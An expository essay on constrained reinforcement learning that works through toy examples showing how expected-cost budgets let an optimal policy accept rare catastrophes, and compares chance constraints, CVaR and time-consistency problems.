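# How expected-cost budgets let policies trade a small chance of catastrophe for reward

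## Expected-cost budgets and what they measure

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, learns by trial and error to collect reward. Constrained reinforcement learning adds a second quantity, cost, which measures whatever else the designer wants to limit, such as collisions, damage or speeding. The agent should then earn as much reward as it can while keeping its cost, usually its average cost, within a limit. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) says that most methods in the field keep the expected cost of a run within a budget, and *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) also describes this as a common approach. An agent can meet such a budget if every run has a low cost, or if nearly every run has no cost and a few have a very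 high one.

### The constrained problem

A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action, or the probabilities of its actions, in each situation. An episode is one complete run of the agent from start to end (many papers say "trajectory"). At step $t$ the agent finds itself in a state $s_t$, takes an action $a_t$, receives a reward $r_t$ and incurs a safety cost $c_t$, which is never negative. Adding up over the episode gives the return $R$ and the episode cost $C$:

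$$R = \sum_t r_t, \qquad C = \sum_t c_t .$$

Both totals vary from one episode to the next, because the starting state, the environment's responses and often the policy's own choices involve chance.

A Markov decision process is the standard model of such step-by-step decisions. It consists of the states, the actions, the rewards and the probability of each next state, which depends only on the current state and action. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds the costs and a budget $d$, and the problem becomes

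$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}[R] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C] \le d,$$

where $\pi$ is the policy and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over all the episodes that $\pi$ could produce. In the simulated locomotion tasks that Tetteh and Fleming study, a step costs 1 if the robot exceeds a speed threshold and 0 otherwise, an episode lasts at most 1,000 steps, and $d = 25$. So the robot may speed for 25 steps in an average episode. No single episode has to stay within 25.

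*A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) credits the framework to Eitan Altman's 1999 book. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) extended it to neural networks and trained policies with thousands of parameters on simulated robots. Its method keeps every training update close to the budget, which is still a limit on expected cost.

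Their expectation differs from $\mathbb{E}[C]$ in one respect. It uses a discount factor $\gamma$, a number of at most 1, and multiplies a cost at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$:

$$J_C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\Big] \le d .$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, a cost at step 100 counts for about 37% of its size. A discount factor below 1 keeps the sum finite when episodes have no fixed end and puts more weight on the near future. That weighting is questionable for safety. Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*, set $\gamma = 1$ for one of their safety constraints, reasoning that in many engineering applications a future threat matters as much as a present one. Many implementations train on discounted costs and report the undiscounted total.

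### How training enforces the budget

The usual way to handle the constraint is to turn it into a price. The Lagrangian method introduces a cost multiplier $\lambda \ge 0$ and works with the function

$$L(\pi, \lambda) = \mathbb{E}[R] - \lambda\,(\mathbb{E}[C] - d).$$

The term $\lambda d$ does not depend on the policy. For a fixed $\lambda$, then, maximising $L$ is ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward $r_t - \lambda c_t$ in place of $r_t$, and any algorithm that can maximise a reward can do it. What remains is to find the right $\lambda$, and training does this as it goes:

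1. Run a batch of episodes with the current policy and average their costs. Call the average $\hat{C}$.
2. Change the policy a little in the direction that raises the average of $r_t - \lambda c_t$.
3. Replace $\lambda$ by $\lambda + \eta(\hat{C} - d)$, or by 0 if that number is negative, where $\eta$ is a small step size.
4. Go back to the start with the new policy and the new $\lambda$.

Suppose $\lambda = 0.5$, $\eta = 0.01$ and $d = 25$. If the batch averages a cost of 35, $\lambda$ rises to 0.6, which increases the penalty on each unit of cost. If the next batch averages 15, $\lambda$ falls back to 0.5. Kushwaha and colleagues interpret the multiplier as the penalty for violating the constraint, so a high $\lambda$ at the end of training means that the agent is giving up a lot of reward to reduce cost by one unit. Step 3 uses only the batch's mean cost.

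In practice, the standard updates may overshoot the limit and oscillate around it, as *CSPO* (2026) illustrates in proposing a gentler correction. Tetteh and Fleming add that when the policy is a neural network, the method does not guarantee that even the mean constraint is met.

A subtler difficulty is that the best weight on a constrained reward may not by itself determine the right policy. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) shows this with a two-state example. An agent in the left state can stay, for a score of 0 on both the main reward and the constrained reward, or move right, for +1 on the main reward and −1 on the constrained one. An agent that starts in the right state gets +1 on both. Only the first step counts, and the constrained reward must average at least 0. Three quarters of episodes start in the left state. Always staying satisfies the constraint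 and earns 0.25 on average. Always moving earns 1, but the constrained reward then averages −0.5. The best permissible policy moves with probability one third, which earns 0.5 and meets the constraint exactly. If the constrained reward is multiplied by the best weight, $\lambda = 1$, and added to the main reward, moving and staying from the left state score the same. Many policies therefore maximize the sum, and most of them either break the constraint or earn less reward than it allows.

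An optimal policy under an expected-cost budget may have to randomise, using up the budget by taking the costly action some of the time.

### Why the expectation became standard

Safety has little to do with the popularity of the expected-cost form. Its attraction is that expected cost behaves mathematically just as expected reward does, a point that Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give as a reason for its prevalence. Write $V_c(s)$ for the expected discounted cost from state $s$ onwards. Then

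$$V_c(s) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,c(s,a) + \gamma V_c(s')\,\big],$$

where $s'$ is the next state. The expected cost from here on equals the expected cost of this step plus the discounted expected cost from wherever the agent lands. Reward obeys the same recursion, so code that learns reward values can learn cost values too, and with a shared discount factor the value of $r - \lambda c$ is simply the value of $r$ minus $\lambda$ times the value of $c$. Nothing in the recursion refers to the cost that the agent has already run up. The probability that $C$ will exceed 25 is another matter, since it depends on whether the episode has so far cost 3 or 24. To get a comparable recursion for their risk constraints, Chow and colleagues had to enlarge the state with a running total of the cost.

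Expectations also make the problem linear. For a policy $\pi$, let $x(s,a)$ be the discounted frequency with which the agent is in state $s$ and takes action $a$:

$$x(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_t \gamma^t\, \mathbb{P}(s_t = s,\ a_t = a).$$

The name for this table of frequencies is the occupancy measure. Expected discounted return is $\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\,r(s,a)$, and expected discounted cost is the same sum with $c$ in place of $r$. Both are linear in $x$. The frequencies must also balance, in that the weight on each state has to equal the weight that starts there plus the discounted weight that flows in from other states, and those conditions are linear as well. The result is a linear program, a type of problem that standard software solves efficiently:

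$$\max_{x \ge 0}\ \sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\,r(s,a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\,c(s,a) \le (1-\gamma)\,d \ \text{ and the balance conditions.}$$

Dividing each $x(s,a)$ by the total for its state gives the action probabilities, which define a policy. This works if there are few states and the designer knows the transition probabilities. Achiam and colleagues note that it does not scale to a walking robot, so practitioners rely on sampling and multipliers.

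Expectations suit the multiplier method because of a result about duality. For any $\lambda$, the maximum of $L$ over all policies is at least as high as the best return that any policy can earn within the budget. Choosing $\lambda$ to minimise this upper bound gives the tightest bound of this kind, and the duality gap is the difference between that bound and the true optimum. If there is a gap, even a perfect search over $\lambda$ gives a value above the true optimum. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) proved in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* that the gap is zero if the reward functions, which in their notation include the constrained quantities, are bounded and some policy satisfies every constraint with room to spare (Slater's condition).

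Their proof mixes the best policy for a tight budget with the best policy for a loose one. For any weighted average of the two occupancy measures, there is a single policy with exactly that measure, and its return and cost are the same weighted averages of the two policies' returns and costs. The best achievable return is therefore a concave function of the budget, meaning that its graph never bends upwards, and this leaves no duality gap. Altman (1998), in *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria*, had already shown, under appropriate conditions, that there is no gap between the linear program for expected total cost and its dual. A gap can open, however, when the transition probabilities are uncertain. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) constructs a small case where this happens,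 and the gap closes again when the uncertainty shrinks to zero.

These are good reasons to prefer expectations if the goal is a solvable problem, but they are no reason to think that the mean is the right quantity to limit.

### Limits on probability and on the tail

A chance constraint limits how often the episode cost exceeds a threshold $k$:

$$\mathbb{P}(C > k) \le \delta .$$

With $k = 25$ and $\delta = 0.01$, at most one episode in a hundred may cost more than 25. Equivalently, the 99th percentile of $C$, known in finance as the value at risk, is at most 25. Robotics papers often use a similar constraint that limits the probability of ever entering an unsafe state during the episode. Mestres and colleagues point out that constraints of this kind are not equivalent to limits on expected cost, although an expected-cost limit can imply one if the cost is chosen suitably. One suitable cost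 is the number of unsafe steps, because, as Wachi and colleagues show, the probability of ever being in an unsafe state is no larger than the expected number of unsafe steps. A budget of 0.01 unsafe steps therefore caps the probability at 1%, but a budget of 25 gives no useful bound because a probability can never exceed 1.

Chance constraints are harder to train on. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) observes that an agent can estimate the probability in such a constraint from experience but has no straightforward way to optimise its policy with respect to it. The paper instead rewrites the constraint as a cumulative cost, but the rewritten condition is necessary, not sufficient, for the original kind of safety. Chow and colleagues worked with the probability directly, and Mestres and colleagues have since derived gradient estimates for both that probability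 and expected costs.

A chance constraint leaves open how bad the bad episodes are. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) measures that, as the average cost of the worst fraction $\alpha$ of episodes:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_{1-\alpha}^{1} F_C^{-1}(u)\,du = \min_{\nu}\Big\{\nu + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(C-\nu,\,0)\big]\Big\}.$$

Here $F_C^{-1}(u)$ is the cost that a share $u$ of episodes does not exceed, so the integral averages over the top end of the cost distribution. The right-hand form is convenient for training because it needs only an ordinary expectation and one extra variable $\nu$. Throughout, $\alpha$ is the fraction of episodes counted as the worst, so $\alpha = 0.1$ means the worst 10%. Chow and colleagues write the second formula with $1-\alpha$ in place of $\alpha$, so their 0.9 corresponds to 0.1 here.

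Tetteh and Fleming give the example of a policy that incurs zero cost in 90 of 100 episodes and a cost of 100 in each of the other ten. Its mean cost is 10, well within a budget of 25, but its $\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.1}$ is 100, four times the budget.

The strictest variant is a sample-path constraint, which requires $\mathbb{P}(C \le d) = 1$, so every episode must stay within the budget, apart from events of probability zero.

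### Two policies with the same mean

*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) compares a sample-path constraint with an expected-cost constraint in about the smallest problem where they differ. The agent repeatedly chooses left or right. Each choice of left brings one unit of reward and one unit of damage, and choosing right ends the collecting. Under a sample-path limit of $d$, the best policy goes left exactly $d$ times and then right. Under an expected limit of $d$, the paper's optimal policy goes left each time with probability $d/(1+d)$. The paper fixes the sample-path limit at 5. If both limits are 25, the policy for the expected limit goes left each time with probability 25/26.

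| | Counts to 25 | Tosses the coin |
|---|---|---|
| Expected return | 25 | 25 |
| Expected cost | 25 | 25 |
| Episodes that cost more than 25 | none | 36% |
| Episodes that cost 100 or more | none | 2% |
| $\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.1}$ | 25 | about 84 |

Both policies satisfy $\mathbb{E}[C] \le 25$ with equality and earn the same return, so they are equally good under the constrained problem. The multiplier $\lambda$ doesn't distinguish them either, because $\mathbb{E}[C] - d$ is zero for both and $\lambda$ does not change if the mean is estimated accurately. More generally, any two policies with equal mean cost satisfy or violate the budget by the same margin, whatever the shape of their cost distributions.

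Without discounting, both policies go left 25 times and right once per episode on average, so their occupancy measures are identical. The linear program is easy to solve because its variables are occupancy measures, but it can't distinguish these two policies because both correspond to the same point.

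## A choice between a safe route and a risky one

In the left-or-right problem, the policy that never cost more than 25 earned as much reward as the one that often did, so a designer could have chosen the safer policy without losing reward. But when taking a risk increases reward, the best policy under an expected-cost budget includes that risk.

Suppose an agent chooses once per episode between two routes to the same destination. The safe route earns a reward of 10 and has no cost. The risky route earns 12 on every trip, but one trip in 200 ends in a catastrophe with a cost of 10,000. The expected cost of the risky route is 0.005 × 10,000 = 50, and the budget is again 25.

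### The best policy within the budget

A policy in this problem amounts to a single number, the probability $p$ of taking the risky route:

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = 10 + 2p, \qquad \mathbb{E}[C] = 50p .$$

The budget requires $50p \le 25$, so $p$ can be at most one half. The return rises with $p$, so one half is the best choice. The agent then takes each route half the time, earns 11 on average and has an expected cost of exactly 25. The probability of a catastrophe is 0.5 × 0.005 = 0.0025, or 2,500 catastrophes per million episodes. The other 997,500 episodes have zero cost.

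The best policy uses the whole budget because unused budget has no value in the constrained problem. When $p$ is below one half, raising it by 0.01 adds 0.02 to the return and 0.5 to the expected cost, which improves the policy as long as the total cost stays within 25. Beutler and Ross (1985), in *Optimal Policies for Controlled Markov Chains with a Constraint*, proved a general version for long-run averages of reward and cost. If the policies with the highest reward all break the limit and some policy stays below it, then some optimal policy has an average cost equal to the limit.

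The gain from the risk can be tiny. If the risky route earned 10.01 instead of 12, the best policy would still take it half the time. This would earn an extra 0.005 of reward per episode and cause the same 2,500 catastrophes per million episodes.

A smaller budget helps only in proportion:

| Budget $d$ | Share of risky trips | Expected return | Catastrophes per million episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
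| 50 or more | 100% | 12 | 5,000 |
| 25 | 50% | 11 | 2,500 |
| 2.5 | 5% | 10.1 | 250 |
| 0.25 | 0.5% | 10.01 | 25 |
| 0.01 | 0.02% | 10.0004 | 1 |

A designer who can tolerate one catastrophe in a million episodes needs a budget of 0.01. That may be too small if the budget also has to cover minor costs. With $d = 0.01$, the simulated robots that incur a cost of 1 for each step of speeding could speed for only one step per hundred episodes on average. If the designer instead sets the budget to allow for speeding, the constraint lets the agent use it on catastrophes.

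### What the multiplier charges for a catastrophe

The function that the Lagrangian method works with is, for this problem,

$$L(p,\lambda) = 10 + 2p - \lambda(50p - 25) = 10 + 25\lambda + (2 - 50\lambda)\,p .$$

The value of $p$ that maximises $L$ depends on the sign of $2 - 50\lambda$. If $\lambda$ is below $2/50 = 0.04$, the sign is positive and always taking the risky route maximises $L$. If $\lambda$ is above 0.04, always taking the safe route does. At $\lambda = 0.04$, every $p$ gives $L = 11$.

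This multiplier also solves the dual problem. The maximum of $L$ over $p$ is $12 - 25\lambda$ when $\lambda$ is below 0.04 and $10 + 25\lambda$ when it is above, so it is smallest at $\lambda = 0.04$, where it equals 11. The best return within the budget is also 11, so there is no duality gap.

The multiplier is the extra reward the agent gains per extra unit of cost budget, which here is 0.04. A catastrophe of 10,000 cost units is therefore equivalent to 0.04 × 10,000 = 400 units of reward. We can get the same figure without the multiplier. The risky route earns 2 extra units of reward per trip and causes one catastrophe per 200 trips, so the agent gains 400 units for each catastrophe.

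The figure of 10,000 drops out of this price. For a catastrophe of cost $M$, the expected cost of the risky route is $0.005M$, so

$$\lambda M = \frac{2}{0.005M}\times M = 400 .$$

If the designer raises the catastrophe's cost a hundredfold, to 1,000,000, the multiplier falls to 0.0004, so the penalty per catastrophe (the multiplier times the cost) stays at 400 units of reward. The higher cost does make catastrophes rarer, because the budget now allows only 25 per million episodes instead of 2,500. But the penalty depends only on how much extra reward the risky route offers and how often it ends in catastrophe. At the original cost of 10,000, a risky reward of 10.01 gives a penalty of 2 and a risky reward of 110 gives a penalty of 20,000, yet the best policy takes the risky route half the time in both cases. So the multiplier reflects how tempting the risk is, and a designer shouldn't read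 it as an estimate of how bad the catastrophe is.

### Markov's bound

An expected-cost budget does limit how likely a catastrophe can be, provided that costs are never negative. Let $\mathbf{1}\{C \ge M\}$ be 1 if an episode costs at least $M$ and 0 otherwise. Then in every episode

$$M \cdot \mathbf{1}\{C \ge M\} \le C .$$

If the episode costs at least $M$, the left side is $M$, which is no more than $C$. If it costs less, the left side is 0, which is also no more than $C$ because $C$ is not negative. Averaging both sides over all episodes gives

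$$M\,\mathbb{P}(C \ge M) \le \mathbb{E}[C] \le d, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \mathbb{P}(C \ge M) \le \frac{d}{M} .$$

This bound is Markov's inequality. With $d = 25$ and $M = 10{,}000$, it is 0.0025, which equals the catastrophe probability of the best policy in the two-route problem.

The probability reaches the bound only if the policy uses the whole budget and every episode costs either 0 or $M$. The half-and-half policy meets both conditions, so no policy with a budget of 25, in any environment with non-negative costs, can have a higher chance of an episode that costs 10,000 or more. Maximising the return has therefore produced the highest catastrophe probability that the budget permits.

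The bound is useful to a designer who knows $M$. The maximum frequency of a catastrophe falls in proportion to its cost, so a cost of 1,000,000 can occur in at most 25 episodes per million. But a budget of 25 rules out little at lower costs, since it allows up to a quarter of episodes to cost 100 or more.

The guarantee is weaker if costs can be negative. *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan and Zhu, 2024) uses negative costs to represent refuelling stations on a car journey. If every episode without a catastrophe had a cost of −10, a catastrophe with a cost of 10,000 could have a probability of 35/10,010, or about 0.35%, while the average stayed at 25. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints* (Xiong, Du and Huang, 2023) criticises limits on expected cost partly for this reason. When a limit measures each step's cost against a threshold,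 steps below the threshold offset steps above it, and a small total can hide a very large cost at a single step.

The same derivation works with other functions of the cost. *Risk-Sensitive Inhibitory Control for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) replaces the right-hand side of the first inequality with an exponential expression and takes expectations to bound the probability that a system leaves its safe states. An exponential grows much faster than the cost itself, so a limit on its average restricts extreme episodes much more tightly than a limit on the average cost.

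### Why the best policy tosses a coin

Always taking the safe route uses none of the budget, and always taking the risky route has an expected cost of twice the budget, so only a policy that mixes the two routes uses the budget exactly.

Larger problems have the same structure. A deterministic policy always takes the same action in the same state, and a finite problem has only finitely many such policies. Each one is a point on a graph with expected cost on the horizontal axis and expected return on the vertical. The best achievable return for each budget forms a chain of straight segments that join some of these points. The two-route problem has one segment, from (0, 10) to (50, 12). A budget usually falls inside a segment, and the best policy there is a mixture of the policies at its two ends. If the budget falls on a corner, a deterministic policy is enough.

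Beutler and Ross's proof uses the multiplier $\lambda$ to find the two policies to mix. As $\lambda$ rises, the cost of the policy that maximises reward minus $\lambda$ times cost never rises, and at some critical value it may jump from above the limit to below it. The policies from just before and just after the jump are equally good at the critical value, and the agent chooses between them by tossing a biased coin at each step. In the two-route problem, the cost jumps from 50 to 0 at $\lambda = 0.04$, and the coin is fair. With many steps, the coin also changes which states the agent visits, so the cost of the mixture is not simply the weighted average of the two policies' costs. It still varies continuously with the coin's bias, so some bias meets the limit exactly.

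One constraint is enough to make randomising necessary, although Kushwaha and colleagues associate randomising with having several. Each added constraint can require only a little more of it. According to *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints*, a problem with $K$ limits on long-run averages never requires randomising in more than $K$ states. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* proves a similar result for discounted totals, where an optimal policy needs at most one more action per constraint than a deterministic policy does. *Constrained Markov decision processes for response-adaptive procedures in clinical trials* (2024) uses a version of this result for trials with a fixed number of patients, in which the treatment of later patients depends on earlier outcomes.

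The policy would be just as dangerous without the coin. *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies* also shows that, with a single constraint on a long-run average, a policy that rotates through actions in a fixed order is optimal. Over a long series of trips, the agent could alternate between the safe route and the risky one. Its choices would involve no randomness, and the average would still be 2,500 catastrophes per million trips.

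Banning mixtures and allowing only one fixed action per state would not help in general either. In the current example, a ban would leave only the policy that always takes the safe route. But if the catastrophe happened on one risky trip in 400 instead of one in 200, the expected cost of the risky route would be exactly 25. The best deterministic policy would then take it every time, with the same 2,500 catastrophes per million episodes. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* mentions other reasons to want deterministic policies, including accountability and the difficulty of explaining a random decision. It also proves that even checking whether any deterministic policy satisfies the constraints is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case.

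The need for a mixture also makes training awkward, because any multiplier other than 0.04 pushes $p$ to 0 or 1. The same post simulates a problem of almost the same form, with one state, two actions and a best probability of one half. The policy settled at one half when the multiplier changed faster than the policy. With the speeds reversed, which the post describes as the usual arrangement in papers that use two speeds, the policy kept swinging between its two extremes. In the two-route problem, a policy trained this way would cause no catastrophes if training stopped at one extreme and 5,000 per million episodes if it stopped at the other.

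### If 10,000 is the true disutility

Many researchers would not call the half-and-half policy safe. Chow and colleagues call the expectation risk-neutral and use "risk" to mean attention to unlikely events with serious consequences. Xiong and colleagues object that a limit on expected violations lets the agent occasionally enter unsafe states. McMahan and Zhu argue that safety on average doesn't help an agent in the episode where the harm occurs, just as a car can't run on its expected fuel.

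A defender of the budget can reply, following expected-utility theory, that an average is the right summary if the cost already measures how bad each outcome is. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that if someone's preferences between gambles satisfy a few consistency conditions, there is a numerical utility whose expected value ranks the gambles in the same order. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) extends the theory to decisions made step by step. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues set out to specify when a goal amounts to maximising an expected total of rewards.

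If losses are judged by their expected cost, a 0.0025 chance of losing 10,000 is as bad as a certain loss of 25. A designer who would accept a certain loss of 25 in every episode for one more unit of reward then has no reason to refuse the gamble for the same reward. Anyone who accepts the certain loss but not the gamble must think that one catastrophe is worse than 400 losses of 25, in which case 10,000 is too low a cost for it. The dispute is then about the size of the cost and the budget rather than the use of an average.

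I think this reply succeeds as a defence of averaging, but it gives less support to the budget than it seems to.

Suppose that cost and reward are in the same units. The safe route then has an expected utility of 10, the risky route 12 − 50 = −38, and the half-and-half policy 11 − 25 = −14, so the best policy is to take the safe route on every trip. If a catastrophe were equivalent to losing less than 400 units of reward, the best policy would be to take the risky route on every trip. At exactly 400, all the policies have the same expected utility.

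The half-and-half policy is strictly the best under the budget, but it is never the only best choice for someone who maximises expected utility, because the utility of a coin toss always lies between the utilities of its two outcomes. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2021) makes the general point that no fixed reward for each state and action can express a class of problems that includes constrained ones. A defender who appeals to expected utility therefore has to explain why the designer uses a budget instead of subtracting the disutility of a catastrophe from the reward. One possible answer is that the designer doesn't know the exchange rate between the two, but then nobody has established that 400 units of reward are worth a catastrophe.

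Whether the harm is recoverable also matters a lot. An insurer that covers a million independent trips and pays 10,000 for each catastrophe should expect about 2,500 claims, with a standard deviation of about 50, so its bill will almost certainly be between 24 and 26 per trip. The average therefore describes the insurer's costs very well.

Suppose instead that the first catastrophe ends the operation for good. Under the half-and-half policy, half of operators would be out of business within 277 trips. The average operator would last 400 trips and earn about 4,400 in total. An operator that always took the safe route would earn as much in 440 trips and could then carry on. Expected utility can account for this, but only if the cost of a catastrophe includes all the reward the operation would have gone on to earn, as well as the immediate damage. With 10,000 trips still to come at 10 each,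 that reward is 100,000, far above the price of 400.

### If the cost is 1 for a catastrophe and 0 otherwise

Another reply is to keep the expected-cost budget but redefine the cost. If an episode has a cost of 1 when it contains a catastrophe and 0 otherwise, its expected cost is the probability of a catastrophe, so the budget limits that probability directly.

Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, construct such a cost for problems with many steps. They assume that the designer knows which states are unsafe and that an agent can never leave them. An agent that enters one passes once through a special state that costs 1, then stays forever in a second state that costs nothing. The total cost of an episode is therefore 1 if the agent ever fails and 0 otherwise, so the budget $\delta$ is the tolerated probability of failure. With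 a discount factor below 1, $\delta$ instead limits a weighted average of the failure probabilities over different lengths of time.

In the two-route problem, the expected cost of the risky route becomes 0.005. The old budget of 25 would now allow any policy, so the designer must choose a new one. A budget of 0.0025 restores the half-and-half policy, with a return of 11 and 2,500 catastrophes per million episodes. The multiplier becomes 2/0.005 = 400, which is the penalty for one catastrophe in units of reward, with no conversion needed. A budget of 0.000001 allows one catastrophe per million episodes.

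This is a strong answer to the claim that expectations are unsuitable for safety, since a probability is itself the expectation of a yes-or-no quantity. Mestres and colleagues use this fact to treat both kinds of limit within one formulation, as expected values of a function of the whole episode. The change also lets a designer or regulator see and dispute a limit of "at most 2,500 catastrophes per million episodes", which is hidden in "an average cost of at most 25". Because a CMDP can have several constraints, the designer can set a separate budget for catastrophes and a larger one for speeding.

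The agent will still use up whatever probability of catastrophe the designer allows, as long as the risk increases its expected reward. The reply also requires the designer to identify the catastrophic states in advance and apply their cost once per episode. A limit that holds only on average over the steps, as in *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods*, is not enough. An agent that spends one step in every hundred in an unsafe state is safe 99% of the time, but every 100-step episode contains an unsafe step.

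A yes-or-no outcome also makes learning harder because it tells the agent little about how to improve, especially when almost every training episode ends without a catastrophe. *Synthesizing Safe Policies under Probabilistic Constraints with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) therefore counts how often an episode violates the safety requirement, which gives the agent a finer signal. A count of zero still means that the episode had no violation, but the average count is no longer the probability of failure. Across 10,000 episodes, an average of 0.01 violations could mean that 100 episodes had one violation each or that a single episode had 100.

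## Large costs allowed on rarely reached branches

In the two-route problem, the agent chose how often to run the risk, but in many problems chance decides which situation the agent faces. For example, a delivery robot may find its usual road blocked, or a language model may receive an unusual prompt. Each possible situation is a branch, and an expected-cost budget limits only the average cost over branches, weighted by their probability. An agent that keeps its costs low on the common branches can therefore incur very high costs on a rare one and still stay within the budget.

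Suppose the budget is 25 and 99% of episodes cost 20 each. Those episodes contribute 0.99 × 20 = 19.8 to the average, which leaves 5.2. The remaining 1% of episodes may then cost 5.2/0.01 = 520 on average, more than 20 times the budget.

### How the allowance grows

Let $p$ be the probability that an episode reaches the rare branch, $x$ the average cost of the episodes that reach it and $m$ the average cost of the others. The budget requires $px + (1-p)m \le d$, so

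$$x \le \frac{d-(1-p)m}{p} = m + \frac{d-m}{p} .$$

If the common episodes cost less than the budget, the allowance grows without limit as $p$ shrinks. For $m = 20$ and $d = 25$:

| Probability of the branch | Allowed average cost on it | Contribution to the overall average |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 70 | 7 |
| 1% | 520 | 5.2 |
| 0.1% | 5,020 | 5.02 |
| 0.01% | 50,020 | 5.002 |

For a branch that comes up once in 2,000 episodes, the allowance is 10,020, so an agent could cause a catastrophe with a cost of 10,000 every time it got there and still meet the budget. Markov's bound holds, since one in 2,000 is below 0.0025, but it limits the probability of catastrophe across all episodes, and for anyone on the rare branch the catastrophe would be certain.

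The agent will incur these costs only if they raise its return. An action on the rare branch that earns $r$ more and costs $c$ more adds $pr$ to the expected return and $pc$ to the expected cost, so $p$ cancels when the agent compares them. It takes the action if $r$ exceeds $\lambda c$, as it would on a common branch. Rarity makes the action add so little to the expected cost that the agent can take it every time it reaches the branch without exhausting the budget, though it doesn't improve the action's ratio of reward to cost. If the best policy leaves some of the budget unused, $\lambda$ is zero and the agent takes the action for any gain in reward.

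When the common episodes cost more than the budget, the rare branch must cost enough less than the budget to bring the expected cost within it. With $m = 26$, the allowance for the rare branch is $26 - 1/p$, which is 16 if the branch has a probability of 10%. If its probability is below 1/26, no policy can meet the budget.

### Haviv's problem

*On constrained Markov decision processes* (Haviv, 1996) gives a well-known example in which averaging over branches tightens a limit in this way. *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (Chong, Miller and Adaska, 2011) reproduces the example and proposes a resolution. The limit applies to how often the agent visits bad states in the long run, not to the total cost per episode, but the arithmetic is the same.

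The process starts in state $x$ and ends up in one of three chains, groups of states that it never leaves. With probability one half it enters chain 1, where the agent earns nothing and spends 20% of its time in bad states. Otherwise it reaches state $y$, the only place where the agent has a choice. Action $a$ leads to chain 2, where the agent earns \$10 per step. Action $b$ leads to chain 3, where it earns \$20 per step and spends 10% of its time in bad states. The expected frequency of bad states must not exceed 12.5%.

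If the agent picks $b$, the expected frequency is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.15, which is above the limit of 0.125, so it has to pick $a$. But an agent that started at $y$ under the same limit could pick $b$, because its expected frequency would be 0.1, and earn twice as much.

The limit that really applies at $y$ comes from the formula for the rare branch, with $d = 0.125$, $m = 0.2$ and $p = 0.5$:

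$$\frac{0.125 - 0.5\times 0.2}{0.5} = 0.05 .$$

Chain 1 exceeds the limit by 0.075. Since the process is as likely to enter chain 1 as to reach $y$, the limit at $y$ falls by the same 0.075. The agent at $y$ therefore has to be more careful because of unavoidable harm in chain 1, even though it will never enter that chain.

This conflicts with Bellman's principle of optimality, on which most of reinforcement learning relies: the rest of an optimal policy is also optimal from any state the policy reaches. A plan has the closely related property of time consistency if an agent that solved the problem again partway through would still follow the rest of the plan. Haviv's agent plans to choose $a$, but if it reached $y$ and solved the problem again with a limit of 0.125, it would choose $b$.

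The conflict arises only when there are at least two chains that the process cannot leave, as is often the case in safety problems. *On Bellman's principle of optimality and Reinforcement learning* (2023) points out that any task of reaching a target while avoiding an unsafe set has this structure, because the target and the unsafe set are separate end points.

### Squander or save

A second example from Chong and colleagues shows averaging loosening a limit. A person wins the lottery with a small probability $\varepsilon$. A winner can squander the money or save it, and a loser can buy a yacht or go without. Each choice leads to a different chain, with its own level of enjoyment and its own share of time spent broke. The expected share of time spent broke must not exceed 0.3. Chow and Pavone (2015), in *A Time Consistent Formulation of Risk Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control*, list the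 numbers:

| Outcome and choice | Enjoyment | Share of time broke |
|---|---|---|
| Win, squander | 50 | 1 |
| Win, save | 30 | 0.05 |
| Lose, buy a yacht | 20 | 0.4 |
| Lose, no yacht | 10 | 0.2 |

When $\varepsilon$ is small, nearly everyone loses, and the yacht would put losers above 0.3. So losers go without and are broke 20% of the time, which leaves the winner a limit of

$$0.2 + \frac{0.3-0.2}{\varepsilon} .$$

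For $\varepsilon = 0.1$ this is 1.2. Nobody can be broke more than 100% of the time, so the winner has no limit and squanders the money. Chong and colleagues give $\varepsilon < 1/11$ as the condition for squandering, although with these numbers any $\varepsilon$ up to 1/8 is small enough. They stress that winning does not make the spending any safer, and the winner can ignore the risk only because winning was so unlikely.

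The plan is again time inconsistent, because a winner who solved the problem afresh with a limit of 0.3 would save. Chow and Pavone work through the case $\varepsilon = 0.1$ with a method that sets a separate limit for each outcome. They report that the best policy is to save either way, for an average enjoyment of 12. This seems to be a mistake, because their constraint permits limits of 1 for a winner and 0.2 for a loser, which average 0.28, and squandering only after a win gives 14.

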